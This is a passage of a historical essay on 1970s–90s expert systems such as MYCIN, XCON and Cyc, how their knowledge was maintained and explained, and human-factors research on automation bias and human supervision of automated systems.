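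This problem is milder than Polanyi's. Digital's experts could state the missing knowledge once an error reminded them of it, but seeing a program misidentify faces would not help most people explain how they recognise a face. Knowledge engineers could recover forgotten knowledge by showing experts more cases, but they had no such method for skills that nobody could put into words. Davis therefore thought his approach suited medical or investment advice, but not the aspects of speech or scene recognition that depend on processing raw signals.

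Experts also disagreed with each other. MYCIN's evaluators often differed over the same prescription, so rules from several specialists like them would probably have conflicted. Buchanan wrote that a program could catch blatant contradictions, but that other conflicts were too subtle for either a program or a knowledge engineer to catch. Projects therefore put one expert, a "knowledge czar", in charge of everyone's contributions. This made the rules more consistent but gave one specialist's judgement great weight on questions where others might differ, and users could not tell from a rule that it was open to dispute.

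Rules also interacted, so they were hard to write one at a time. MYCIN's designers had assumed that an expert could write a rule without looking at the others or learning how the program would use it, but they later admitted that both assumptions were wrong. Experts had trouble choosing a certainty factor for a rule on its own, and some wanted to see similar rules first so that they could rank the new evidence against the evidence in those rules.

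To help, the group wrote a program that checked the rules of ONCOCIN, their cancer system, for contradictions, redundancy and gaps. Another program counted how often each MYCIN rule succeeded and found some that never did. Such a rule might contain a mistake, or it might cover a very unusual case, as much of an expert's knowledge does, so an expert still had to decide which it was. The designers concluded that they had underestimated how much an expert needs to know about the whole system to add to it safely.

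By 1986 knowledge acquisition was a research field of its own. The *Proceedings of the Knowledge Acquisition for Knowledge-Based Systems Workshop* (1986), from a meeting in Banff, Canada, list 42 papers. Some describe programs that interview experts, and others use measuring techniques from psychology. Several discuss deriving knowledge from examples, as Meta-DENDRAL, a companion to DENDRAL, had done in the 1970s.

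### The upkeep of XCON

Digital put R1 into regular use in January 1980 and called it XCON. The technical editor who had been configuring these orders became the program's "supervisor". He checked its diagrams, gave the correct ones to the technicians who assembled the computers, and reported the faults. An engineer at Digital corrected errors in the component descriptions, but errors in the rules went uncorrected until McDermott's next monthly visit.

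Six experts checked the program's work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details that human editors did not work out. Digital expected the program to configure at least 90 per cent of orders correctly before long. But between May and December 1980, staff at the assembly plants reported problems with about 40 per cent of orders. The problems fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the data people had entered, and mistakes by the person filing the report.

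On these figures, the program's own knowledge was at fault in roughly 24 per cent of orders, about the same rate as the 12 mistakes in 50. The supervisors raised false alarms on about 8 per cent. McDermott's explanation was that XCON had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders and was still "a very inexperienced configurer".

| Date | Rules | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | First demonstration, on simple orders |
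| September 1979 | 750 | Experts had criticised its work on harder orders |
| June 1980 | 500 | Carnegie Mellon had rewritten the program |
| December 1980 | 850 | Programmers had added functions and missing knowledge |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | The program covered all VAX-11 computers made in the US |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Digital was writing a successor |

The rewrite took about four person-months and eliminated some 150 rules by removing duplication, finding more general rules and simplifying the method. McDermott thought that builders had to add knowledge a little at a time, but that this tends to leave a convoluted knowledge base that is hard to understand.

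Some of the growth came from changes in what Digital wanted. XCON added missing parts to incomplete orders, which had been one of the main reasons for building it. But in July 1980, a plant manager complained about the added parts. His plant assembled what it could from an incomplete order and asked the customer about the rest, so it could not use a diagram with extra parts. It took about 50 new rules to provide what he needed.

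Digital also needed people who could maintain the program. In *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside the company, Polit recalls that most of the first maintainers were engineers without expertise in AI. They needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could take over. Digital later gave such staff a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, because a knowledge base that nobody updates soon becomes obsolete.

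*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, reports that by 1987 about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, or about 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, to make its successor easier to maintain. Digital had good reason to keep doing this maintenance. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that the system had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with an accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent, and saved an estimated $25 million a year.

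A later method, called ripple-down rules, let experts maintain a system without a team of programmers. An expert who sees a wrong answer adds an exception to the rule that produced it. The exception applies only where that rule would have applied, so the expert does not need to understand the rest of the knowledge base. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) reports that experts using such systems went on adding knowledge for years. The data are logs from Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company that sells the method, but they show what experts did in real use, which the demonstration of TEIRESIAS could not.

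### Which commercial systems lasted

Few owners needed their expert systems as much as Digital needed XCON. For *Early Expert Systems: Where Are They Now?* (1995), the management researcher T. Grandon Gill telephoned the owners of commercial systems in 1992, using a catalogue compiled in 1987. He found that about a third of the systems were still thriving, while most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned.

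Gill concluded that these systems were short-lived mainly because users had not accepted them, their developers had left, the organisation had struggled to move from development to maintenance, or its priorities had changed, rather than because of technical or economic failure. The people he surveyed may have found it easier to blame management than their own product. But the loss of its experts had also helped to end work on MYCIN. Developers who leave take with them much of what they know about how the rules fit together, and the next maintainer has to work it out again.

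### Cyc and the case for more knowledge

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist, thought expert systems were slow to build and quick to fail because they contained too little knowledge. In 1984, at MCC, a Texas research consortium of American companies, he started Cyc, a project to write down common sense in a form a computer could use. He set out the argument in 1986, with Mayank Prakash and Mary Shepherd, in *CYC: Using Common Sense Knowledge to Overcome Brittleness and Knowledge Acquisition Bottlenecks*.

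Expert systems were brittle, meaning they failed sharply on cases their designers had not foreseen. Lenat attributed this to a lack of general knowledge. For example, a program that diagnoses skin diseases might conclude that a rusty car has measles, because it has no rule that cars do not catch diseases. He also thought knowledge acquisition was slow because each project started almost from nothing, whereas people learn new facts by connecting them with what they already know. He therefore proposed to encode by hand, in a program called Cyc, the everyday knowledge that the author of an encyclopedia assumes readers already have. He expected that Cyc could learn much of the rest by reading once it had enough of this knowledge.

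This argument depends on each addition making the next one easier. At XCON, additions became harder over time, but its rules were about cabinets and cables, whereas Lenat expected the benefit to come from general concepts that many fields share. Only a very large project could test this. In 1995 he reported that Cyc had taken about a hundred person-years and contained roughly a million hand-written statements about some 100,000 concepts.

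The work continued at Cycorp, which Lenat led until his death in 2023. The company found customers in government and industry, but Cyc did not reach the stage at which it could get most of its knowledge by reading. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus pointed out in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could do, so it is hard to say how far short it fell. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, later argued against building human knowledge into AI programs at all. Lenat did not accept that conclusion, and in a 2023 paper with Marcus he proposed combining Cyc with language models, which had learned from text without the hand-written foundation he had once thought necessary.

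## How people questioned, used and misjudged expert systems

The experts who wrote MYCIN's rules could find its errors because they knew what the rules were for, but a doctor who consulted the program did not know this and had to judge its advice from what appeared on the screen. MYCIN's designers thought doctors would want reasons before acting on a computer's prescription, so they added two commands, WHY and HOW, which a doctor could type whenever the program asked a question.

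### WHY and HOW

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN restates this as a question about why it matters where the patient caught the infection, then displays the rule it is trying to apply. The organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. Under this rule, if the patient did not catch it in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN goes one step up its chain of goals and displays the rule that uses the organism's family to identify the organism.

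HOW works in the opposite direction. When the doctor asks how MYCIN concluded that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, the program identifies the rule it used. That rule assigned a certainty of 0.8 to this conclusion and 0.2 to the alternative, that oxygen stops the organism's growth. When the doctor then asks how MYCIN determined that the organism is gram-negative, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor had answered.

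MYCIN could answer doctors' questions because it stored each consultation as a tree of goals. For every goal, the tree listed the rules the program had tried, whether each had succeeded and, if not, why it had failed. The WHY command moved up the tree, and the HOW command moved down it. The doctor could also type questions in English. If asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, for example, MYCIN looked for what had stopped the relevant rules from applying. It interpreted these questions with about 50 sentence patterns and a dictionary of some 1,400 words, a method its designers called crude.

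MYCIN's explanations came from the same rules and record that produced its advice, so they described the reasoning it had followed. This helped doctors trace errors, but it did not make the explanations good reasons for a prescription, as Clancey discovered when he tried to teach with them.

### What the rules left out

Clancey's thesis project was GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. The idea was obvious because a teaching program called SCHOLAR had inspired Shortliffe's question-and-answer style for MYCIN, as Clancey recalls in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*. GUIDON was running by early 1979. Clancey had expected routine engineering, since MYCIN could already explain its reasoning. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1982) reports that he was completely surprised by how little those explanations could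 help a student.

One of his examples is a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN could display the rule but not this reason for it, because nobody had put it into the program. The program could prescribe correctly without the reason in ordinary cases, but a doctor needs to know it in unusual ones. If the infection might kill the child and tetracycline is the best treatment, a doctor who knows that the danger is only to the teeth can choose to break the rule.

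The rules also left the strategy of diagnosis implicit. About 40 rules for bacterial meningitis began with the same conditions in the same order: the infection is meningitis, there is only circumstantial evidence, and the meningitis is bacterial. The order makes no logical difference, but it determined what MYCIN investigated first, and so made the program work from broad categories of disease to narrow ones, as a doctor might. Nothing in the rules marked the order as deliberate, so the program could not explain it.

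Other conditions only prevented silly questions. One rule applied to alcoholic patients over 17, and its author included the age so the program would not ask whether a small child drank. A student would have seen five conditions that seemed equally important medically.

When several rules applied to the same goal, MYCIN tried them in numerical order, so sometimes there was no strategy to explain. If a student wanted to know why the program had asked about crowded housing before alcohol, the answer was often that one rule had a lower number than the other.

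*Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the 1984 book, concedes much of this. It notes that an if-then rule looks the same whether it records a definition, a known cause, a statistical correlation, a rule of thumb or a coincidence at one hospital. The difference matters to anyone who must decide whether a rule still holds in a new place. Clancey describes a fungal meningitis that appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area. Patients normally caught it by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley, but these patients had not been there. Unusual winds had carried the organism to them. Working this out required an understanding of how the disease spreads, which a program that held only the usual association between the disease and travel to the valley would lack.

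Adding the reasons was hard. When Clancey's group asked doctors to justify rules they followed, the doctors very often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were evidently not describing their usual reasoning. Any reason can also need explaining itself, so explaining the tetracycline rule soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey concluded that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches something they already accept, such as the idea that a drug should not disfigure a child.

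But an explanation can satisfy people and still be false. Medical students had long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Biologists had discredited this explanation, but Clancey still thought it helped people remember the rule. Such an explanation may do no harm to a student who wants to recall a correct rule, but it would be a poor guide for a doctor deciding whether to trust a program, because a bad rule could come with an equally appealing explanation.

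### Two programs that kept the reasons

Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt MYCIN's medical knowledge as NEOMYCIN. They stored the strategy of diagnosis separately from the medical facts, as general instructions that mentioned no particular disease. One such instruction was to consider the common causes of a suspected condition before the unusual ones, and the program used the medical facts to determine which causes were unusual. They spent many hours with the original authors working out what the old rules were for.

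*Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) compares how MYCIN and NEOMYCIN respond when a doctor asks the reason for one of their questions. When MYCIN has asked whether a patient lives in crowded conditions, it displays a rule that links crowding weakly (0.2) to one species of bacteria. When NEOMYCIN has asked whether a patient has been in hospital recently, it explains that it is looking into the patient's medical history in general to fill out the picture, and that it still has broad questions to ask. A student can use this approach with other patients, but the explanation still gives no medical reason for any particular rule. Clancey acknowledged that NEOMYCIN, like the other systems he compared, did not use knowledge of such medical reasons in its reasoning.

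William Swartout, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concentrated on the missing reasons. In the spring of 1979 he had medical students and fellows use a program he was working on, which advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to a poisonous one. They asked questions aloud, and he answered them himself. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) sorts the questions into three kinds. The first asked how the program had calculated something, and the second asked for a justification. One user, for example, asked why the program advised temporarily reducing the dose, and Swartout explained that the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The third kind came from users who did not understand what the program was asking them.

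An explanation taken from the program's own steps could answer only the first kind of question. Swartout compared an expert system to a recipe, which a cook can follow to bake a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. The program's designer knew the reasons for its steps, but those reasons were not in the code.

His solution was to have another program, XPLAIN, write the advisor and record how it did so. XPLAIN started with two bodies of knowledge. One held textbook facts, for instance that digitalis can make parts of the heart other than its natural pacemaker set the beat, and that high blood calcium can do the same. The other held general methods, such as looking for conditions that make a patient more sensitive to a drug and lowering the dose when they are present. XPLAIN combined the method with the facts to produce an instruction to check calcium and reduce the digitalis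 dose if the calcium was high. Its record of this step let it later give a doctor the reason for the instruction, which was that high calcium and digitalis together raise the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm.

XPLAIN rebuilt major portions of the digitalis advisor in this way. The method also made some later changes easier, since most of the principles for anticipating sensitivity to digitalis could apply to other drugs. But somebody had to supply the facts and principles in a form the program could use, in addition to everything the advisor needed to work. This was a considerable extra demand when obtaining experts' knowledge was already the bottleneck.

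XPLAIN did not address the third kind of question. One user in Swartout's trials had to tell the advisor whether the patient's renal function was stable. The patient's kidneys were impaired but not getting worse, and the user was unsure whether that counted as "stable". Swartout was there and confirmed that it did. Without him, the user might have typed the wrong answer, and the program would then have given a sound explanation of advice based on a misunderstanding.

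### What doctors said they wanted

In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe surveyed 146 physicians about computer consultation programs. Of these, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980. The other 61 were Stanford faculty and affiliated local doctors who answered a questionnaire mailed to 149. The physicians rated 15 possible requirements for a consultation program from −2 (unimportant) to 2 (important).

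| A consultation program should… | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its decisions to doctors | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| make tests and treatments more cost-efficient | 0.85 |
| take little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
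| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

Doctors who answered Teach and Shortliffe's questionnaire put explanation first and freedom from error near the bottom. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate it was. Doctors may still have cared about accuracy. The questionnaire asked whether a program should never make a mistake, and doctors who do not expect perfection from a human consultant may have thought it unreasonable to demand it of a machine.

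Most of the physicians had also never used the programs they were describing, and 46 per cent had no experience with computers at all. They rated ease of use at only 0.35, yet MYCIN's designers had expected slow consultations to put doctors off. Questionnaire requests may be a poor guide to what people will tolerate on a busy ward.

These doctors were not typical either. Those in private practice expected fewer benefits from such programs than academics did, which worried Teach and Shortliffe because private doctors were the majority of the profession. They warned in a footnote that they could not generalise with certainty to the whole country, which is safer than the statement in their recommendations that there was no reason to expect a markedly different result from a national survey. A survey of preferences also could not establish whether explanations help a doctor notice bad advice,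 which is what an overseer needs explanations to do.

### Letting the doctor decide first

Perry Miller, an anaesthetist and computer scientist at Yale, changed the order of events by having the doctor propose a plan first. With his program ATTENDING, which he described in the early 1980s, the doctor entered the patient's problems, the planned operation and a proposed anaesthetic plan. The program then wrote a few paragraphs on the risks and benefits of that plan and its alternatives. Miller called this critiquing.

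He had good reasons to prefer it in medicine. Competent doctors often treat the same patient differently, as MYCIN's evaluators had, and a critic can accept a reasonable plan that differs from its own. The doctor remains responsible for the patient and, with a critic, has to think through the case before seeing any advice. The Stanford group adopted a similar approach in a version of ONCOCIN after doctors complained about having to override its treatment suggestions. According to Hasling and colleagues, this version had the doctor solve the problem first and then pointed out significant differences from its own solution.

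Critiquing also has drawbacks. The doctor must enter a complete plan, which takes time, and a doctor who doesn't know what to do gets no help starting one. The program can also critique only what its rules cover. When it produces no criticism, the doctor cannot easily tell whether the plan is good or the program lacks the relevant rule.

Some later evidence favours the approach. In *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (1999), Guerlain, Smith and colleagues tested a critiquing program with blood-bank technologists, who had to identify antibodies in patients' blood. Technologists who used the program made fewer wrong identifications than a control group. The study covered one well-defined laboratory task, in which the program could follow the technologists' work as they marked up their results.

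### Technicians who gathered data for a machine

Most expert systems kept the arrangement Miller wanted to avoid. The program decided what to ask, the user found the answer and typed it in, and at the end the user accepted or rejected a solution. In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) observed technicians of varying experience using such a system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The system told the technicians what to observe and measure, and they reported the results to it.

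In theory, the technician needed to know little more than how to carry out each instruction, but situations kept arising that the designers had not allowed for. Some faults were outside the system's competence, and some equipment was in an unusual condition. Instructions left out details that the technician had to supply. Technicians also made slips, and after they entered a wrong observation, the system kept reasoning from it and sent them to test parts unrelated to the fault.

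The technicians did best when they took an active part. They needed their own idea of what might be wrong, and they had to understand the equipment and the expert system well enough to notice when its questions weren't helping and redirect it. Those who passively followed its instructions were less able to notice this. The design therefore relied on knowledge and initiative that it gave the technicians no reason to use. Roth and colleagues studied one system for one kind of equipment, so it is unclear how often such trouble occurs elsewhere. Still, the causes they found, such as incomplete instructions and data entry slips, are common wherever people work with machines.

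A WHY command would have only partly solved the problem. It could have shown technicians which hypothesis the system was testing, but those who had not formed their own would have had nothing to compare it with.

### Routes suggested early or late

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994), Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy described a controlled experiment on the timing of a computer's suggestions. They gave 30 airline pilots flights that had run into trouble, such as storms ahead, and asked them to choose a new route. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning program. In the first, the pilot sketched a route on a map and the computer worked out details such as altitude, fuel and arrival time. In the second, the pilot could also set limits, for instance on turbulence, and request a route that met them. The third version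 suggested a route as soon as the problem came up, and the pilot could then use the other tools to look for a better one.

In one scenario the computer suggested a poor route between large thunderstorm cells, because the program treated the weather forecast as certain and did not account for how quickly such storms can grow or move. Every pilot had the weather on the screen and the training to see the danger, but pilots who had received the suggestion were more likely to choose that route than pilots who had sketched their own. From what the pilots said as they worked, the researchers concluded that the suggestion had affected how they looked at the situation. They tended to start with the computer's plan and check whether it was acceptable, rather than survey the weather and then form a plan. The team found similar effects in work that included dispatchers, the airline staff who plan and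 follow flights from the ground.

This is an early example of what researchers later called automation bias. It also shows a weakness in the common assurance that a person makes the final decision. The pilots were completely free to reject the route and had good tools for finding another, but the early suggestion still influenced them.

Withholding suggestions did not fully solve the problem, because sketching each alternative by hand takes effort, and a pilot who examines only a few may miss a good one that the computer would have found at once. The second version, which required the pilot to first say what kind of route they wanted, was meant to provide some of the benefits of both sketching and computer suggestions. But it used the same incomplete weather model, so a pilot who asked for a route could still receive the bad one.

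### Suchman and the photocopier

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, found more basic misunderstandings. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she filmed pairs of first-time users working with a large photocopier that had a computerised help system. They had to do jobs such as making two-sided copies of a bound document, and the recordings captured their reasoning because they talked to each other about what to do next.

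The help system first asked what kind of copies the users wanted. It then assumed they were following the procedure for that job and displayed the instructions one at a time. It could detect only certain actions, such as a pressed button or an opened cover. Suchman transcribed the sessions in parallel columns, separating the small part of what the users did and said that the machine could detect from the rest.

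The columns show two kinds of trouble. Sometimes the users thought they had made a mistake when they had not. For example, the machine might repeat an instruction because there was another page to copy, and they would think their first attempt had failed. At other times they made a mistake without knowing it. An action that was wrong for the job they had in mind could register on the sensors as a correct step in some other job, and the machine would carry on with its instructions. A human helper in the room would have noticed the users' puzzled conversation, which the machine had no access to.

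Designers of intelligent machines had assumed that people act by carrying out plans, so a machine that knew a user's plan could interpret what the user did. Suchman argued that a plan is one of many resources people use and does not determine their actions in detail. A canoeist may plan her route down some rapids, but once in the water she responds to the current with whatever skill she has. What people do depends on circumstances they could not fully foresee, and Suchman called this situated action.

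Defenders of planning models thought Suchman had attacked a caricature. In *Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation* (1993), Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, replied that a plan need not be a rigid script, since people make sketchy plans and revise them as they see what happens, and programs that work with symbols can do the same. They also argued that the robots and programs often cited as proof that intelligent action needs no symbols did use symbols. Suchman answered that she had never denied that people plan and that she wanted to know how plans relate to what people do. Clancey, who had become sympathetic to the idea of situated action, also published a reply to Vera and Simon.

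The photocopier sessions involved only a few pairs of beginners and one machine, which is too little evidence to settle a dispute about the nature of thought. Vera and Simon could explain the same confusion by saying that the help system had a poor plan and too few sensors. The two sides disagreed less about the practical problem than they seemed to. A program that interprets people's actions by assuming they are following a particular plan will misinterpret them when the assumption is wrong, and it needs some way to find the error. More sensors would have reduced the problem, but they could not have detected that a user had misunderstood the word "original".

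### Designing the person and machine together

By then, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who had both done research on people in high-risk settings such as nuclear power plants, had proposed a different approach to design. In *Cognitive Systems Engineering* (1983), they argued that a person and a machine working on a problem together form one system, and that designers should treat them as one. They later called this a joint cognitive system. "Cognitive" here means that the system uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and change its actions.

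They pointed out that operators have a mental model of the machine, and that every machine also has assumptions about its operator built into it, whether or not the designer intended them. The technicians' expert system was built on the assumption that the operator would take readings and type them in accurately, and the photocopier on the assumption that the operator would carry out a known procedure. When such assumptions are wrong, improving the machine's reasoning may not help, because the errors arise in the interaction between the person and the machine.

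Roth, Woods and their colleagues applied this to expert systems. They wanted the person to manage the problem and use the machine as one source of knowledge among several, with strengths and limits the person could learn. A designer would then begin by asking what makes the work difficult for people and which parts of it a computer could make easier. Designers usually began instead by building a program that could solve the problem, then found ways to get users to supply its data and accept its answer.

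None of these studies proved that systems that follow this design advice perform better. A person and machine together are also harder to test than a program alone, because the test needs trained users and realistic cases, and the results depend on who the users are. But the advice does show a gap in MYCIN's blinded evaluation, which tested the program without a doctor using it. The flight-planning experiment suggests that nobody can predict from a program's score alone how well a person will do with its help. The pilots who took the bad route might well have avoided it with less help. The researchers learned this only because they included a case in which the computer's advice was poor.

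## What research on automation found about human supervisors

The airline pilots who received a bad route from a planning program only had to accept or reject advice. In real cockpits and control rooms, machines had long carried out decisions as well, while people watched and stepped in when something went wrong. Human factors researchers first studied how to divide work between people and machines, and later how that division affected the people doing their share.

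### Dividing the work

In 1951 a committee under the psychologist Paul Fitts published a report on air traffic control that listed what people and machines each did better. It rated people higher at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement. It rated machines higher at responding quickly, repeating routine tasks, calculating and doing many things at once. A designer could use this list to assign each task in a job to whichever side did it better. But this method gives each task wholly to one side, so it does not fit a case like MYCIN, where the program proposed a prescription and the doctor decided whether to use it.

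Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who worked on remotely operated undersea vehicles, described the cases in between. Their 1978 scale has ten levels of automation, paraphrased here from a later version.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists the possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
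| 4 | Recommends one action |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person |

MYCIN was at level 4. An AI agent that asks for permission before it takes an action is at level 5 for that action.

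A single level of automation cannot describe a system that automates one part of a task and leaves another to the person. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided tasks into four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it.

TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, has different levels of automation at different stages. It gathers information by querying the transponders of nearby aircraft, then calculates how soon one of them will come dangerously close. Both stages are highly automated. If the danger is near, the system selects one manoeuvre and announces it, for example "Climb", which is level 4 automation of the decision stage. On most airliners the pilot then flies the manoeuvre, so the last stage has little automation. Airbus later introduced a version in which the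 autopilot can fly it, which raises the level of the fourth stage only.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, thought that automating most of a job could make the rest of it harder. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) starts with designers who consider operators unreliable and try to eliminate them, but still leave them whatever tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, often with little support for doing them. Licklider had noticed these leftover tasks in 1960, but Bainbridge also asked whether anyone could do them well.

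One of these tasks is watching for rare failures. Bainbridge cited experiments by Norman Mackworth to argue that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can detect failures instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Plants often made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

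Checking the machine's decisions is harder still, and Bainbridge called it "an impossible task". The plant has a computer because it decides faster than the operator and takes more into account, so the operator cannot check each decision as it happens. At best he can judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why his view should prevail when he disagrees with the computer.

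The operator must also take over when the machine fails, but automation has removed the practice this requires. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of monitoring, an expert may control the process like a beginner. The takeover also comes at a difficult time, since a process that needs manual control probably has something wrong with it.

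Supervisors also need to know what the process is currently doing. Operators who ran a process by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to respond to an alarm at once does not have that time. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. Researchers have since looked for a similar loss of skill among doctors who use AI.

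She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Operators could control the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations would have to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also wanted machines to fail obviously, because an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control. If people had to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, it should use methods and work at a speed they could follow, even if this was less efficient. Fitts's list did not help with these problems because it did not cover how the person and the machine would work together or how the person would stay skilled.

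Bainbridge's paper draws on other people's studies and some observations of her own, including one of a plant where operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. Its claim that monitoring is humanly impossible is overstated. Mackworth's observers, who watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps, missed more of them after the first half hour but still caught most. Even a modest decline matters, however, if a single missed failure can destroy a plant.

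*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends Bainbridge's criticism to the human factors profession, which tends to treat variation in what people do as a liability to control through training, procedures, design and automation. It argues that few of these measures would work if people did not keep adjusting what they do. Bainbridge had made a similar point about procedures. They cannot cover every event, so employers who train operators to follow instructions still rely on them to use their own judgment where the instructions fall short.

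### Taking over from an expert system

Bainbridge's operator who lacks a feel for the process has what researchers now call poor situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley defined situation awareness as a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. She measured it by stopping a simulation without warning, blanking the screens and questioning the person about the situation.

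Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied what happens when people lose their automated help. Their subjects made navigation decisions at one of five levels of automation. An expert system played no part, gave advice, acted with the subject's consent, acted unless the subject objected, or made the decisions itself. The system then failed, and all the subjects had to decide without it.

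Subjects who had poorer situation awareness under automation also took longer to decide after the automation failed. This is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who have been watching a task instead of doing it take over more slowly and less well. Awareness fell most under full automation and less when subjects kept some control. Subjects lost track of what the basic facts meant more than of the facts themselves. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people process information passively when a machine decides for them.

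A delay in a laboratory is a limited harm, and nobody in this experiment had years of skill to lose. But the result suggests that the problem can begin well before skills fade, so an organisation could train its operators regularly and still find them slow to take over.

Endsley's next large experiment showed that automating a decision does not always reduce awareness. For *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), she and David Kaber had thirty people do a changing control task at various levels of automation, with occasional failures. In normal operation, people benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but they recovered less well from failures if they had no part in that work. When the computer selected among the options, awareness went up and workload went down, while performance improved only slightly. The effect on awareness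 may depend on whether the person uses the freed time to study the situation, and on how much there is to do.

### Errors of omission and commission

In these experiments, the machine failed in a way that forced people to take over. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) studied a more deceptive case, in which an aid keeps working but is sometimes wrong. In their terms, an error of omission is missing an event because the aid did not report it. An error of commission is following a false instruction from the aid despite better evidence against it. Both are forms of automation bias.

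*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges, and press the correct button when the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

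| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of six the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| False instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | no instructions given |
| Correct responses, of 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one student with the aid resisted all six false instructions, and almost a quarter followed every one. Yet the group with the aid did better overall, because most of its instructions were correct. On these figures, the advantage would disappear if the aid mishandled about a fifth of events and people kept following it as often. Averaging also gives every event equal weight, although in a cockpit the few events an aid gets wrong may be the fatal ones.

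Skitka's team arrived at the 3 per cent by counting any response to the six unannounced events, even a wrong one, as noticing them, but required the correct response to the other 88. This makes the unaided students look more vigilant on those six events than on the rest. The comparison between the groups is still fair, because both were scored the same way on the same events.

On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds. The aid did not make the work feel easier or improve their control of the joystick, so they do not seem to have made much use of the attention they saved.

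In a second experiment, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no difference, although this "co-pilot" also had multiplication problems to solve. Neither adding the word "Verify" to each instruction nor telling students that they must check helped. Students taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 false instructions out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The failure of the "Verify" reminder is discouraging for anyone who hopes an on-screen reminder will make people check, including designers of approval prompts, which users may see many times a day.

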